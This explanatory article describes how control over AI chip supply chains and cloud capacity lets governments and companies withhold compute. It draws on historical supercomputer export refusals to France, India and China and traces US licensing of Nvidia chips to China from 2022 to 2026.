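# Restricting access to AI chips and cloud capacity as a geopolitical lever

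## How AI compute is supplied and where supply can be cut off

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images that also suit the matrix arithmetic at the core of modern AI. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, a leading AI project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and Nvidia, the American company that sells most of them, charged about $34,000 for its best one in 2022. Many developers rent the chips from cloud companies instead of buying them.

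Only a few companies design, make and rent out AI chips, so they and the governments with authority over them have some say in who builds large AI systems. They can withhold compute from a customer willing to pay by refusing, rationing or delaying it, attaching conditions to it, or disconnecting it. The United States has done this on the largest scale to China. After earlier controls on particular companies and on chipmaking machines, it has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips as a class since October 2022. The US government was already refusing supercomputers to other countries in the 1960s. Companies also withhold compute for commercial reasons, usually because they have more orders than chips.

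### From a chip design to a rented GPU

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins divide the supply chain into four steps in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. Some companies design and market the chips, others fabricate and package them, others deploy them in data centers, and AI developers use the compute.

Nvidia designs its GPUs but owns no factory that makes them. By Epoch AI's estimate, the top five designers had together delivered some 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Around half were Nvidia's, and they provided over 66% of the computing capacity in use, since Nvidia's chips are more powerful than average. Google came second by volume, mostly with tensor processing units (TPUs) for its own data centers. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares, with Huawei at about 6% of chips in 2025. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a 2025 essay from a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's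 share of the AI chip market much higher, at 80–95%. Part of the gap may come from Google's in-house chips, which have added to the world's compute without going on sale. The higher figure probably better reflects the options of customers who have to buy chips, although Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that the chip company Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

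Nvidia sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints them onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts of a GPU that do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. It also makes chips for Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which draw features smaller than a virus. The United States and several allies control exports of such machines, so they can withhold both advanced chips and the machines needed to make them.

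An AI chip's logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the die at high speed. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all of it. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Chinese companies had bought HBM in bulk before new US export controls cut off sales to them. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, in December 2024.

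TSMC also packages the chips, using a process it calls CoWoS to mount the logic die and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. In a shortage, a chip designer that needs more logic dies can outbid the makers of phones and PCs, but hardly anyone outside AI uses HBM or CoWoS, so increasing their supply requires new factories. TSMC fabricates the dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before, so a stoppage in packaging would reach customers about two months sooner than one in fabrication.

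Finished GPUs go to server makers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro, which install them, often eight to a machine, alongside ordinary processors and networking equipment. The servers may then pass through distributors and resellers before they reach a data center, and sellers lose track of some chips at this stage. In 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

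The largest owners of installed chips are the hyperscalers, the biggest cloud and internet companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Neoclouds, smaller companies whose main business is buying GPUs and renting them out, hold part of the rest. Most developers of the leading AI models do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes. Nor do they use most of the world's supply: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the use of under 4 million H100-equivalents out of about 16 million at the end of 2025, in a tentative estimate by Epoch AI. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the company's flagship GPU of 2022.)

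A company that owns its chips can keep running them after the seller refuses to supply more, but one that rents them loses access if the owner closes its account.

### Which countries have the compute

Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for all other countries. The American share has been growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. By the same report's figures, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

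By other measures, China's share ranges from 5% to 15%. The 15% figure, from May 2025, covers large GPU clusters, where Epoch AI put the US share at about three-quarters. The 5% figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by the owner's nationality and excludes smuggled ones. Including smuggled chips could make a meaningful difference, since Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, or about 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts worldwide.

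Most of the largest AI data centers are also American. In July 2026, China had three of the roughly 60 largest that were running or under construction (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). China's domestic chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

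Most other countries depend on someone else's data centers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud providers in October 2023 and found that only 39 countries hosted the providers' cloud regions, and that 30 of those countries had regions offering GPUs. Customers could rent an H100, then the best chip available, only in the United States and the Netherlands. Availability has changed since, but the survey still illustrates how late the newest chips can reach most countries, even those that no export control targeted.

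### Four properties that make withholding possible

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that distinguish compute from other inputs to AI: it is excludable, detectable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They were writing about regulating AI generally, including for safety, but the same properties help a government that wants to hold back a rival.

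Access to AI compute can be restricted mainly because chips are excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from someone who does, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out, in the simplest case by unplugging it from the network or the power supply. A chip can also do only so much at once, so computing time given to one customer is unavailable to others. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy them once they are published, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

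Large concentrations of chips are hard to hide. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that detection has limits. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs don't show whose model is being trained there. Chips in transit are even harder to track. Epoch's estimate of the compute smuggled into China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which suggests that nobody can measure the trade precisely.

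Compute, unlike researchers' talent, is also quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, so they can write rules with numerical limits. However, Lehdonvirta and colleagues caution against treating compute as a uniform commodity. A chip that excels at one kind of task may do badly at another, so any single number is only a rough measure of its usefulness.

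Because the supply chain is concentrated, a government has to deal with only a handful of companies, and a customer they turn away has few alternatives. Competitors cannot enter quickly, because the machines and know-how took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Concentration looks the least permanent of the four properties. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give their targets a reason to evade them or to build a separate industry. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei now has its AI chips made through a manufacturing chain of its own, though the production estimates above indicate that this chain is still small.

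### The legal tools

The basic tool for restricting supply is the export licence, which a seller must get from its government before sending a controlled item to certain buyers or countries, or for certain uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences for AI chips. BIS can approve an application, approve it with conditions, reject it or leave it undecided, so a licence requirement is not quite a ban.

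Whether a chip needs a licence depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give as:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply–accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is one multiplication and one addition. The letter b is the bit length of the numbers. Halving the bit length makes the numbers less precise but roughly doubles the chip's speed, so multiplying by b keeps the score about the same whichever precision the maker advertises. If the scores at different precisions still differ, the highest one counts.

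Nvidia advertises its 2024 B200 chip, for example, at 20,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the nominal speed. TPP ignores sparsity, so the calculation uses 10,000 trillion operations per second, or 5,000 trillion multiply–accumulate steps. The B200's TPP is therefore 2 × 5,000 × 4 = 40,000.

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the strictest category in the US rules begins at a TPP of 4,800. The B200's TPP is more than eight times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the category if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. This covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. TPP leaves out memory size and bandwidth, which Del Sozzo and colleagues consider particularly relevant to AI. Chipmakers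 can also design chips to stay below a fixed threshold, and Nvidia has made several such chips for China.

Besides controlling chips by their TPP, the United States restricts exports to particular customers through the Entity List. BIS began publishing this list of foreign companies, institutes and individuals in 1997, at first to identify those with links to weapons of mass destruction. Exporters need a licence to send specified American items to anyone on it, but Americans may still buy from listed companies. About 715 Chinese entities were on the list in mid-2024. In September 2025 BIS extended it to subsidiaries in which listed companies hold at least half the shares, then suspended the extension that November after negotiations with Beijing. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027. For now, exports to a listed company's subsidiary do not automatically require the same licences,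 and Washington can use the suspended rule as leverage in negotiations.

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so US export controls would not reach far if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing rules to an item made abroad if the maker used certain American technology or software, or factory equipment derived from them, and if the item is going to a destination or buyer that the rule covers. Almost all advanced chip factories use American tools, so in practice the US government can bar a Taiwanese company from supplying a Chinese one.

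Huawei was the main test of cutting off chip supply. The United States put the company on the Entity List in May 2019 and a year later tightened the rule to cover chips made for it abroad with American technology, but allowed deliveries until September 15, 2020. Huawei had been stockpiling since 2018 and used the extra time to add to its reserves. By the deadline it had enough chips and components to supply its telecoms and server businesses for one and a half to two years.

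All of these tools apply to the movement of goods. A Chinese company that rented a GPU in another country received no goods, so renting abroad stayed largely open until a US rule of November 2026 restricted it.

### Five ways to withhold compute

A government or company can refuse a sale or rental altogether, or ration it so that the customer gets less than it asked for. It can also delay, sometimes without ever giving an answer. Because AI chips become outdated within a few years, a long delay can do much of the same damage as a refusal. Another option is to allow the supply under certain conditions. In December 2025, for instance, the US government agreed to let Nvidia export its H200 chips to approved customers in return for 25% of the sales. Finally, disconnection takes away compute that the customer already has.

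| | Government | Chipmaker | Distributor | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Denies a licence | Declines an order | Declines to resell | Declines to open an account |
| Ration | Sets a quota for a country or buyer | Divides its output among customers | Divides its stock among buyers | Caps the GPUs a customer may rent |
| Delay | Leaves an application undecided | Moves an order down the queue | Ships late | Keeps a customer on a waiting list |
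| Attach conditions | Demands a fee or limits the use | Restricts resale | Demands proof of the end user | Sets terms of service |
| Disconnect | Orders a cloud company to end a service | Can end software updates and support, but the chip still runs | Can end repairs, but the chip still runs | Closes the account |

Every supplier in the chain can withhold future chips, but only a cloud company can readily switch off chips already in use, and it can do so in minutes. A government that wants the same effect has to go through the cloud company or seize the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss building remote enforcement into the chips themselves, which would give chipmakers, or the governments behind them, an ability to switch off chips that they currently lack.

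### A government's power over a company, and a company's own

If Nvidia turns away a Chinese buyer because BIS has denied the licence, the US government has made the decision, and Nvidia would normally rather have made the sale. But Nvidia itself decides who gets its chips when it has 100 and orders for 300. The two kinds of refusal can look identical to the customer, but a government's binds every supplier under its jurisdiction, while a customer refused by a company can try a competitor, if there is one. They also differ in cost, because a company gives up revenue whenever it refuses a sale that it could have filled.

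A government can claim authority over a data center on two main grounds: the data center is within its borders (the territorial principle), or one of its companies operates it (the nationality principle). The nationality principle extends US authority to many data centers abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among those meant for AI. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, though the data on China are thin. These figures are rough because projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. Even when a country pays for a data center on its own soil, the US government can claim authority over that compute if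 an American company runs it.

Legal authority does not guarantee control. As Richardson and colleagues point out, the host country, the operator's home country and the customer's country may all claim authority over the same facility, and the outcome depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. Governments also own few of the chips, so they need companies to check who their customers are and turn away those who are barred.

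A company's power comes from scarcity and from its position in the supply chain. Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a cloud company can reserve scarce processors for its own products and set the terms on which smaller firms, universities and governments get the rest. It may also invest in an AI developer while renting chips to it and competing with it. Marciniak adds that smaller models, openly released models and rented capacity have lowered some of the barriers for newcomers, but newcomers still depend on advanced chips and large clouds.

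A chip company's commercial leverage can help enforce a government's restrictions. One expert interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought that any smuggled GPUs in China were probably in private clusters. A public cloud provider that openly offered them would risk its business with Nvidia, including its supply of unrestricted chips.

Cloud companies treat the number of GPUs in each region as highly confidential. None of the experts in one study, including three from hyperscalers, would or could give a figure. A customer who is told that a region has no capacity left therefore has little means of checking.

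## Supercomputers refused to France, India and China

The United States withheld computing power from other countries long before AI chips existed. In the 1960s it refused large computers to France's nuclear weapons program. In the 1980s it sold India a smaller supercomputer than India had asked for, and in 2015 it stopped Intel from supplying processors for China's Tianhe-2. All three countries also built their own computers, and critics of export controls often cite them as evidence that a refusal only speeds up the development of substitutes. Enough time has passed to check that claim. A refusal can change a country's computer industry without holding back its weapons program, or the reverse, so the two effects should be assessed separately.

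### France and the Control Data 6600

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. The next step was a hydrogen bomb, which takes a great deal of calculation to design. The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) ran the weapons program through its military applications division and also did civilian nuclear research. It regularly bought the largest American computers and was for many years IBM's biggest customer outside the United States, according to Amouyal (1990) in *The Beginnings of Computing Activities at the Atomic Energy Authority, 1952-1972*. In 1964 it became interested in the new 6600 from the American company Control Data. The 6600 ran at about 3 megaflops (million arithmetic operations per second), according to the technical history *CDC 6600*. That was roughly three times the speed of the IBM Stretch, which the French weapons designers already had.

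By then Washington had a policy against such sales. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) opposed new national nuclear forces unless their owners would assign them to NATO, and President de Gaulle wanted an independent one. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk took this to mean denying France anything that would significantly help it build such a force or make the United States look like a major supplier. Two computer sales were pending, and Rusk thought the decision depended largely on whether blocking them would hold the French back enough to justify interfering in trade. He wanted more time to decide. He urged quick approval of a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235, because the United States had promised cooperation in a 1959 agreement and the amount was of marginal use to France. No agreement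 covered the computers, so refusing them carried less diplomatic risk.

*Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965. *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique* (Beltran and Griset, 2006) dates the refusal of a 6600 to May 1966, which may have been a separate decision. In October 1966 the two governments agreed a compromise, the Debré–Fowler arrangement, which lifted the ban only for the CEA's civilian side. The civilian side received a 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. It therefore waited 17 or 29 months for the 6600, depending on which date is right. Some of that wait would have happened anyway, because Control Data delivered the first 6600 only in 1965.

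The ban on sales to the military division stayed in place after the policy behind it had changed. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* documents President Nixon's secret decision in 1970 to help the French missile program. When Control Data applied in July 1975 to sell the weapons designers its larger 7600, officials hesitated because their only guidance was still the 1964 memorandum and the Debré–Fowler arrangement. IBM was also complaining, because the government had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Some officials wanted to approve the computer in exchange for France's signature on the Limited Test Ban Treaty or a stricter French policy on civilian nuclear exports. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, foreign-policy advisers Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that a single computer gave enough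 leverage to obtain either.

In May 1976 Henry Kissinger recommended approval in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He argued that a refusal would not stop France from developing its nuclear forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat", and that the French might improvise by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned.

### Whether the refusal delayed the French hydrogen bomb

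France tested a hydrogen bomb on August 24, 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test, a longer gap than for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or China. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) attributes the delay mainly to the Defense Ministry's refusal to fund thermonuclear research and to the lack of a workable concept for the weapon. The designers ran many simulations on their IBM Stretch computer, but by this account faster computers would not have given them the concept. They found it in 1967, with help from a foreign tip.

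Pierre Billaud directed the design laboratory from 1962 to 1966, so he is not a neutral witness. In June 1965 the head of its fusion branch asked for all the available computing power to develop a new simulation program, and Billaud removed him. The quarrel suggests that computing time was scarce and that a 6600 would have been welcome. Still, the refusal probably delayed the French hydrogen bomb very little. China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in under three years without being able to buy American supercomputers. France held its first thermonuclear test about two years before 1970, which a French minister had mentioned as a possible date in 1962, well before the refusal.

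### What the Plan Calcul produced

The French government launched the Plan Calcul in July 1966 to build up a national computer industry. The plan created a computer company, CII, and a research institute, IRIA, now called Inria. Beltran and Griset write that the American refusal inflamed opinion when relations were already bad over NATO. But they also point to the American company General Electric's 1964 takeover of Bull, France's leading computer maker, which came before either date for the refusal. The government was discussing the research institute by February 1966. France would very likely have started some program of this kind without the refusal. Britain, which had no comparable dispute with Washington, put public money into a merged national computer company, ICL, in 1968.

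The Plan Calcul did not produce a substitute for the 6600. According to Mounier-Kuhn, it aimed at mid-range business computers, and its plans for a large scientific machine, the P4, stayed very vague. CII's Iris 80 roughly matched IBM's 360/60, well below the 360/91 that IBM had developed to compete with the 6600. The article *Plan Calcul* (2022) finds that the government had hoped to avoid running the industry like a state arsenal, but ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. French users kept buying American computers. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country in Europe, including seven from the Control Data 6000 series.

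France eventually got a supercomputer industry. The CEA's *Tera La saga des supercalculateurs* traces it to a simulation program that began in 1996, after France gave up nuclear testing and needed computers to check its warheads instead. The CEA wanted a supply that nobody could interrupt, so it helped a French manufacturer design the machines. The program's first large computer still came from an American company, HP, in 2001. Bull, by then French again, supplied the next one in late 2005, about forty years after the refusal.

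### India and the Cray X-MP

In the mid-1980s the Indian government asked for a Cray X-MP/24, an American supercomputer with two processors, to forecast the monsoon. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials worried that it would use the computer to design nuclear weapons or missiles, and that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. In 1987, after about two years of negotiation, the Reagan administration offered the X-MP/14, which had one processor, with conditions meant to keep it in civilian use. India accepted, and its weather forecasters had the machine in New Delhi by 1989.

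In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years and about 375 million rupees to build a computer capable of one gigaflop, or a billion operations per second. The Cray X-MP/14, by comparison, had a peak of a little over 200 megaflops. C-DAC presented its first machine, the PARAM 8000, in 1991. In theory, the design reached the target with 256 processors.

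The PARAM's peak speed was five times the Cray's, but this overstated its practical advantage. Peak speed is calculated as if every processor were always busy, whereas the PARAM's many small processors had to divide each problem among themselves and spend part of their time exchanging data. Programs written for the Cray also had to be rewritten. C-DAC still depended on foreign processors. The British company Inmos made those in the PARAM 8000, and later models used American chips from Intel and Sun. C-DAC had learned to build supercomputers from components on general sale, but it could not have continued if the United States and its allies had withheld those too.

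The Cray dispute probably explains much of C-DAC's budget and deadline, but not India's interest in parallel computers, since the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore already had one, the Flosolver, running in 1986. Cheap microprocessors were then making such machines practical in many countries.

The effect on India's weapons program is harder to judge. India had asked for the Cray to forecast the weather, and might never have diverted it to weapons work, which the United States wanted to prevent. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which works on India's nuclear weapons, began building its own parallel computers in the early 1990s, also with Intel processors.

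### China and Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2 was already the world's fastest computer when the United States cut off its supply of chips. China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had built it from 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, which did most of the arithmetic. In June 2013 it took first place on the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, at 33.9 petaflops (33.9 million billion operations per second). NUDT planned to raise the machine's theoretical peak from about 55 to about 100 petaflops with newer Intel chips.

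The US government denied Intel a license to supply the upgrade. In February 2015 BIS added NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centers to the Entity List, saying it believed the Tianhe machines were being used for "nuclear explosive activities". The chips Intel had already delivered kept working, and Tianhe-2 stayed at the top of the ranking until June 2016. NUDT replaced the Xeon Phis with an accelerator of its own design, the Matrix-2000, but kept the Intel Xeons. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018 at 61.4 petaflops, with a peak of about 100. NUDT reached the performance it wanted two to three years late. No public evidence shows whether the delay affected Chinese weapons research.

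Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese computer that displaced Tianhe-2 in 2016, reached 93 petaflops with 40,960 processors designed in China. It would almost certainly have been built without the refusal, although it became the standard example of a refusal that backfired. Its builder, the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, was not the organization that built Tianhe-2, and an earlier Sunway computer had run on Chinese processors in 2011. The 16 months after the refusal were also too short to design a new processor and build a machine of that size around it. The refusal may still have made Chinese officials more eager to fund TaihuLight's successors.

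TaihuLight's lead also depended on the benchmark. The Top500 ranks computers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations, which suits machines with a lot of arithmetic power. On HPCG, which like many scientific programs depends more on moving data to and from memory, TaihuLight reached 0.37 petaflops, behind the older Tianhe-2 at 0.58.

### How far the history supports the claim

The Matrix-2000 is the clearest case of a refusal leading to a substitute, because NUDT had planned to buy Intel's chips and made its own when it could not. C-DAC is the next clearest. The Plan Calcul and TaihuLight, probably the two most famous examples, are weaker because the Plan Calcul had other causes and built a different kind of computer, and TaihuLight was already under way. At most, refusals strengthened programs that governments had other reasons to want.

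A refusal can still be useful if a substitute later appears, because a government that only wants to delay a rival may be satisfied with the two or three years that NUDT lost. The French case is a better argument against refusal, since the United States annoyed an ally, cost its own companies sales, and probably had little effect on the French hydrogen bomb.

A country's ability to replace the computers it is refused depends heavily on what it can still buy. France could buy American computers for civilian use, India could buy processors, and China's NUDT kept the Xeon processors it already had. The present controls on AI chips for China also cover high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, which leaves China with fewer parts and tools for building replacements.

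The usual examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the refusals that were followed by an impressive domestic computer. The Soviet Union is rarely included, although the United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet bloc for most of the Cold War, giving Moscow a strong reason to develop replacements. The main Soviet series of large computers, produced from the early 1970s, copied the IBM System/360 of 1964, and Soviet computing remained years behind.

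## American licences for AI chips sold to China

In 2015 BIS cut off Intel's chips for the Tianhe-2 supercomputer by restricting exports to four named Chinese institutions. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to anyone in China. The Biden administration treated the requirement as a security measure and refused to negotiate over it. Since 2025 the Trump administration has granted permission to sell in exchange for a share of the proceeds, and has used that permission in talks with Beijing over rare earths, the metals in the strongest magnets. By late 2026 China was itself restricting purchases of the chips, and Nvidia had stopped shipping chips that it had licences to sell.

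### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The US government imposed the first restriction on August 26, 2022, when it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence, effective immediately, to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. Five days later, Nvidia said in a filing that about $400 million in Chinese sales were at risk that quarter. BIS published a general rule on October 7, and the rule's chip provisions took effect two weeks later. BIS cited China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had stated a broader aim in September, saying that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

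Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. The first was on arithmetic performance, equivalent to a TPP of 4,800. The second was on how fast the chip could exchange data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results. This limit was 600 gigabytes per second, the speed of the A100. Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic performance, slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

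For about a year, Chinese companies could therefore legally buy chips nearly as powerful as the full versions. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, most of them for delivery in 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to work around the slower links. V3, released in December 2024, performed nearly as well as the best American models then on sale.

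BIS dropped the link-speed limit on October 17, 2023. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to require a licence, and weaker chips needed one if their performance was high enough for their die area. Exporters were supposed to have 30 days to adjust, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its main data center chips. Nvidia said that China and the other affected destinations had brought in 20–25% of its data center revenue. In December, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold, she would control the new chip the next day.

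Nvidia still redesigned a chip, producing the H20. It had a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a middle category of controlled chips began, and its large die kept its performance density low. TPP leaves out memory, so the rule did not cover the H20 even though it could read from memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed often limits text generation more than arithmetic does, because a model has to read its parameters from memory again and again. The H20 was therefore good for running large models, though poor for training them.

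| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence required since August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence required since August 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No licence needed until April 2025; first licences in July 2025 |
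| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 40,000 | 1,800 | 8.0 | No sales approved |

### The H20 and the 15% share

Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia had designed the chip for China and had few other buyers for it. According to its filings, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. AMD estimated its own charge for a similar chip, the MI308, at up to $800 million.

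In July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences after all for the same chip, the H20. The promise followed negotiations over rare earths. In April China had answered new US tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and in May Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for a week for lack of rare-earth magnets. In talks in Geneva and London, Beijing agreed to allow rare-earth exports again and Washington agreed to lift some of its own restrictions. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then called the H20 "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

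In August President Trump added a requirement that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20%. The legal basis was doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export licence applications. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published any regulation implementing the payment (Fortune, 2025).

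The government's share was worth very little. The company received licences in late July but had shipped nothing under them a month later, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's August earnings call. The H20 brought in only $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that would be $7.5 million. Kress said large orders had never materialized and blamed geopolitical tensions and Chinese competition, TrendForce reported.

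### Why the Chinese orders did not come

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government had begun to discourage them from buying. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. At the end of that month China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a hidden way to track it or shut it down. Nvidia said it did not. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told the largest Chinese internet companies to stop buying another chip with reduced performance, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in November that new data centers with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips.

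Beijing had some grounds for its suspicion, since members of Congress had proposed in May 2025 that exported AI chips should be able to report their location. It also had an industrial reason to steer Chinese companies away from Nvidia, because their orders could go instead to Huawei or another domestic chipmaker, which needed customers to finance new products and find faults in its software.

American licences are valuable to the Chinese government only if it wants the chips. It lost some computing power when it turned away a weaker chip, but it improved its negotiating position, and the next chip the United States offered was much more powerful.

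### Rare earths and the one-year truce

On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to many subsidiaries of listed companies. China replied on October 9 with much wider controls on rare earths. It added five more of the metals to its licensing list, along with equipment for processing them. It also announced that, from December 1, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for 0.1% or more of the goods' value. China would review licence applications connected with advanced chips case by case.

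The 0.1% rule closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to chips made in Taiwan. China could enforce its rule because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the next day. On October 30 he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side agreed to suspend its newest measure for a year. China's April 2025 controls stayed in force. The United States has since extended its suspension of the subsidiary rule.

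Before October 2025, the United States had mostly been able to tighten its chip controls without damaging retaliation. After that, it had to expect retaliation that could stop car and weapons factories within weeks. Losing AI chips slows Chinese developers over months or years. This difference in speed favors Beijing in a short confrontation, and probably explains why Washington gave up a security rule only a month after issuing it.

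### The H200 and the 25% fee

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. He said he had informed Xi, who "responded positively". Neither government had publicly included the H200 in the October truce, so it is unclear whether the offer was part of a bargain. Allowing sales of the H200 was far more generous than allowing sales of the H20, since the H200's TPP is nearly seven times as high.

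BIS put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, but it now reviews each one individually if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. Those limits allow the H200 but exclude Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200. The exporter must certify that American customers have enough supply. For each type of chip, the total computing power it sends to China must not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first.

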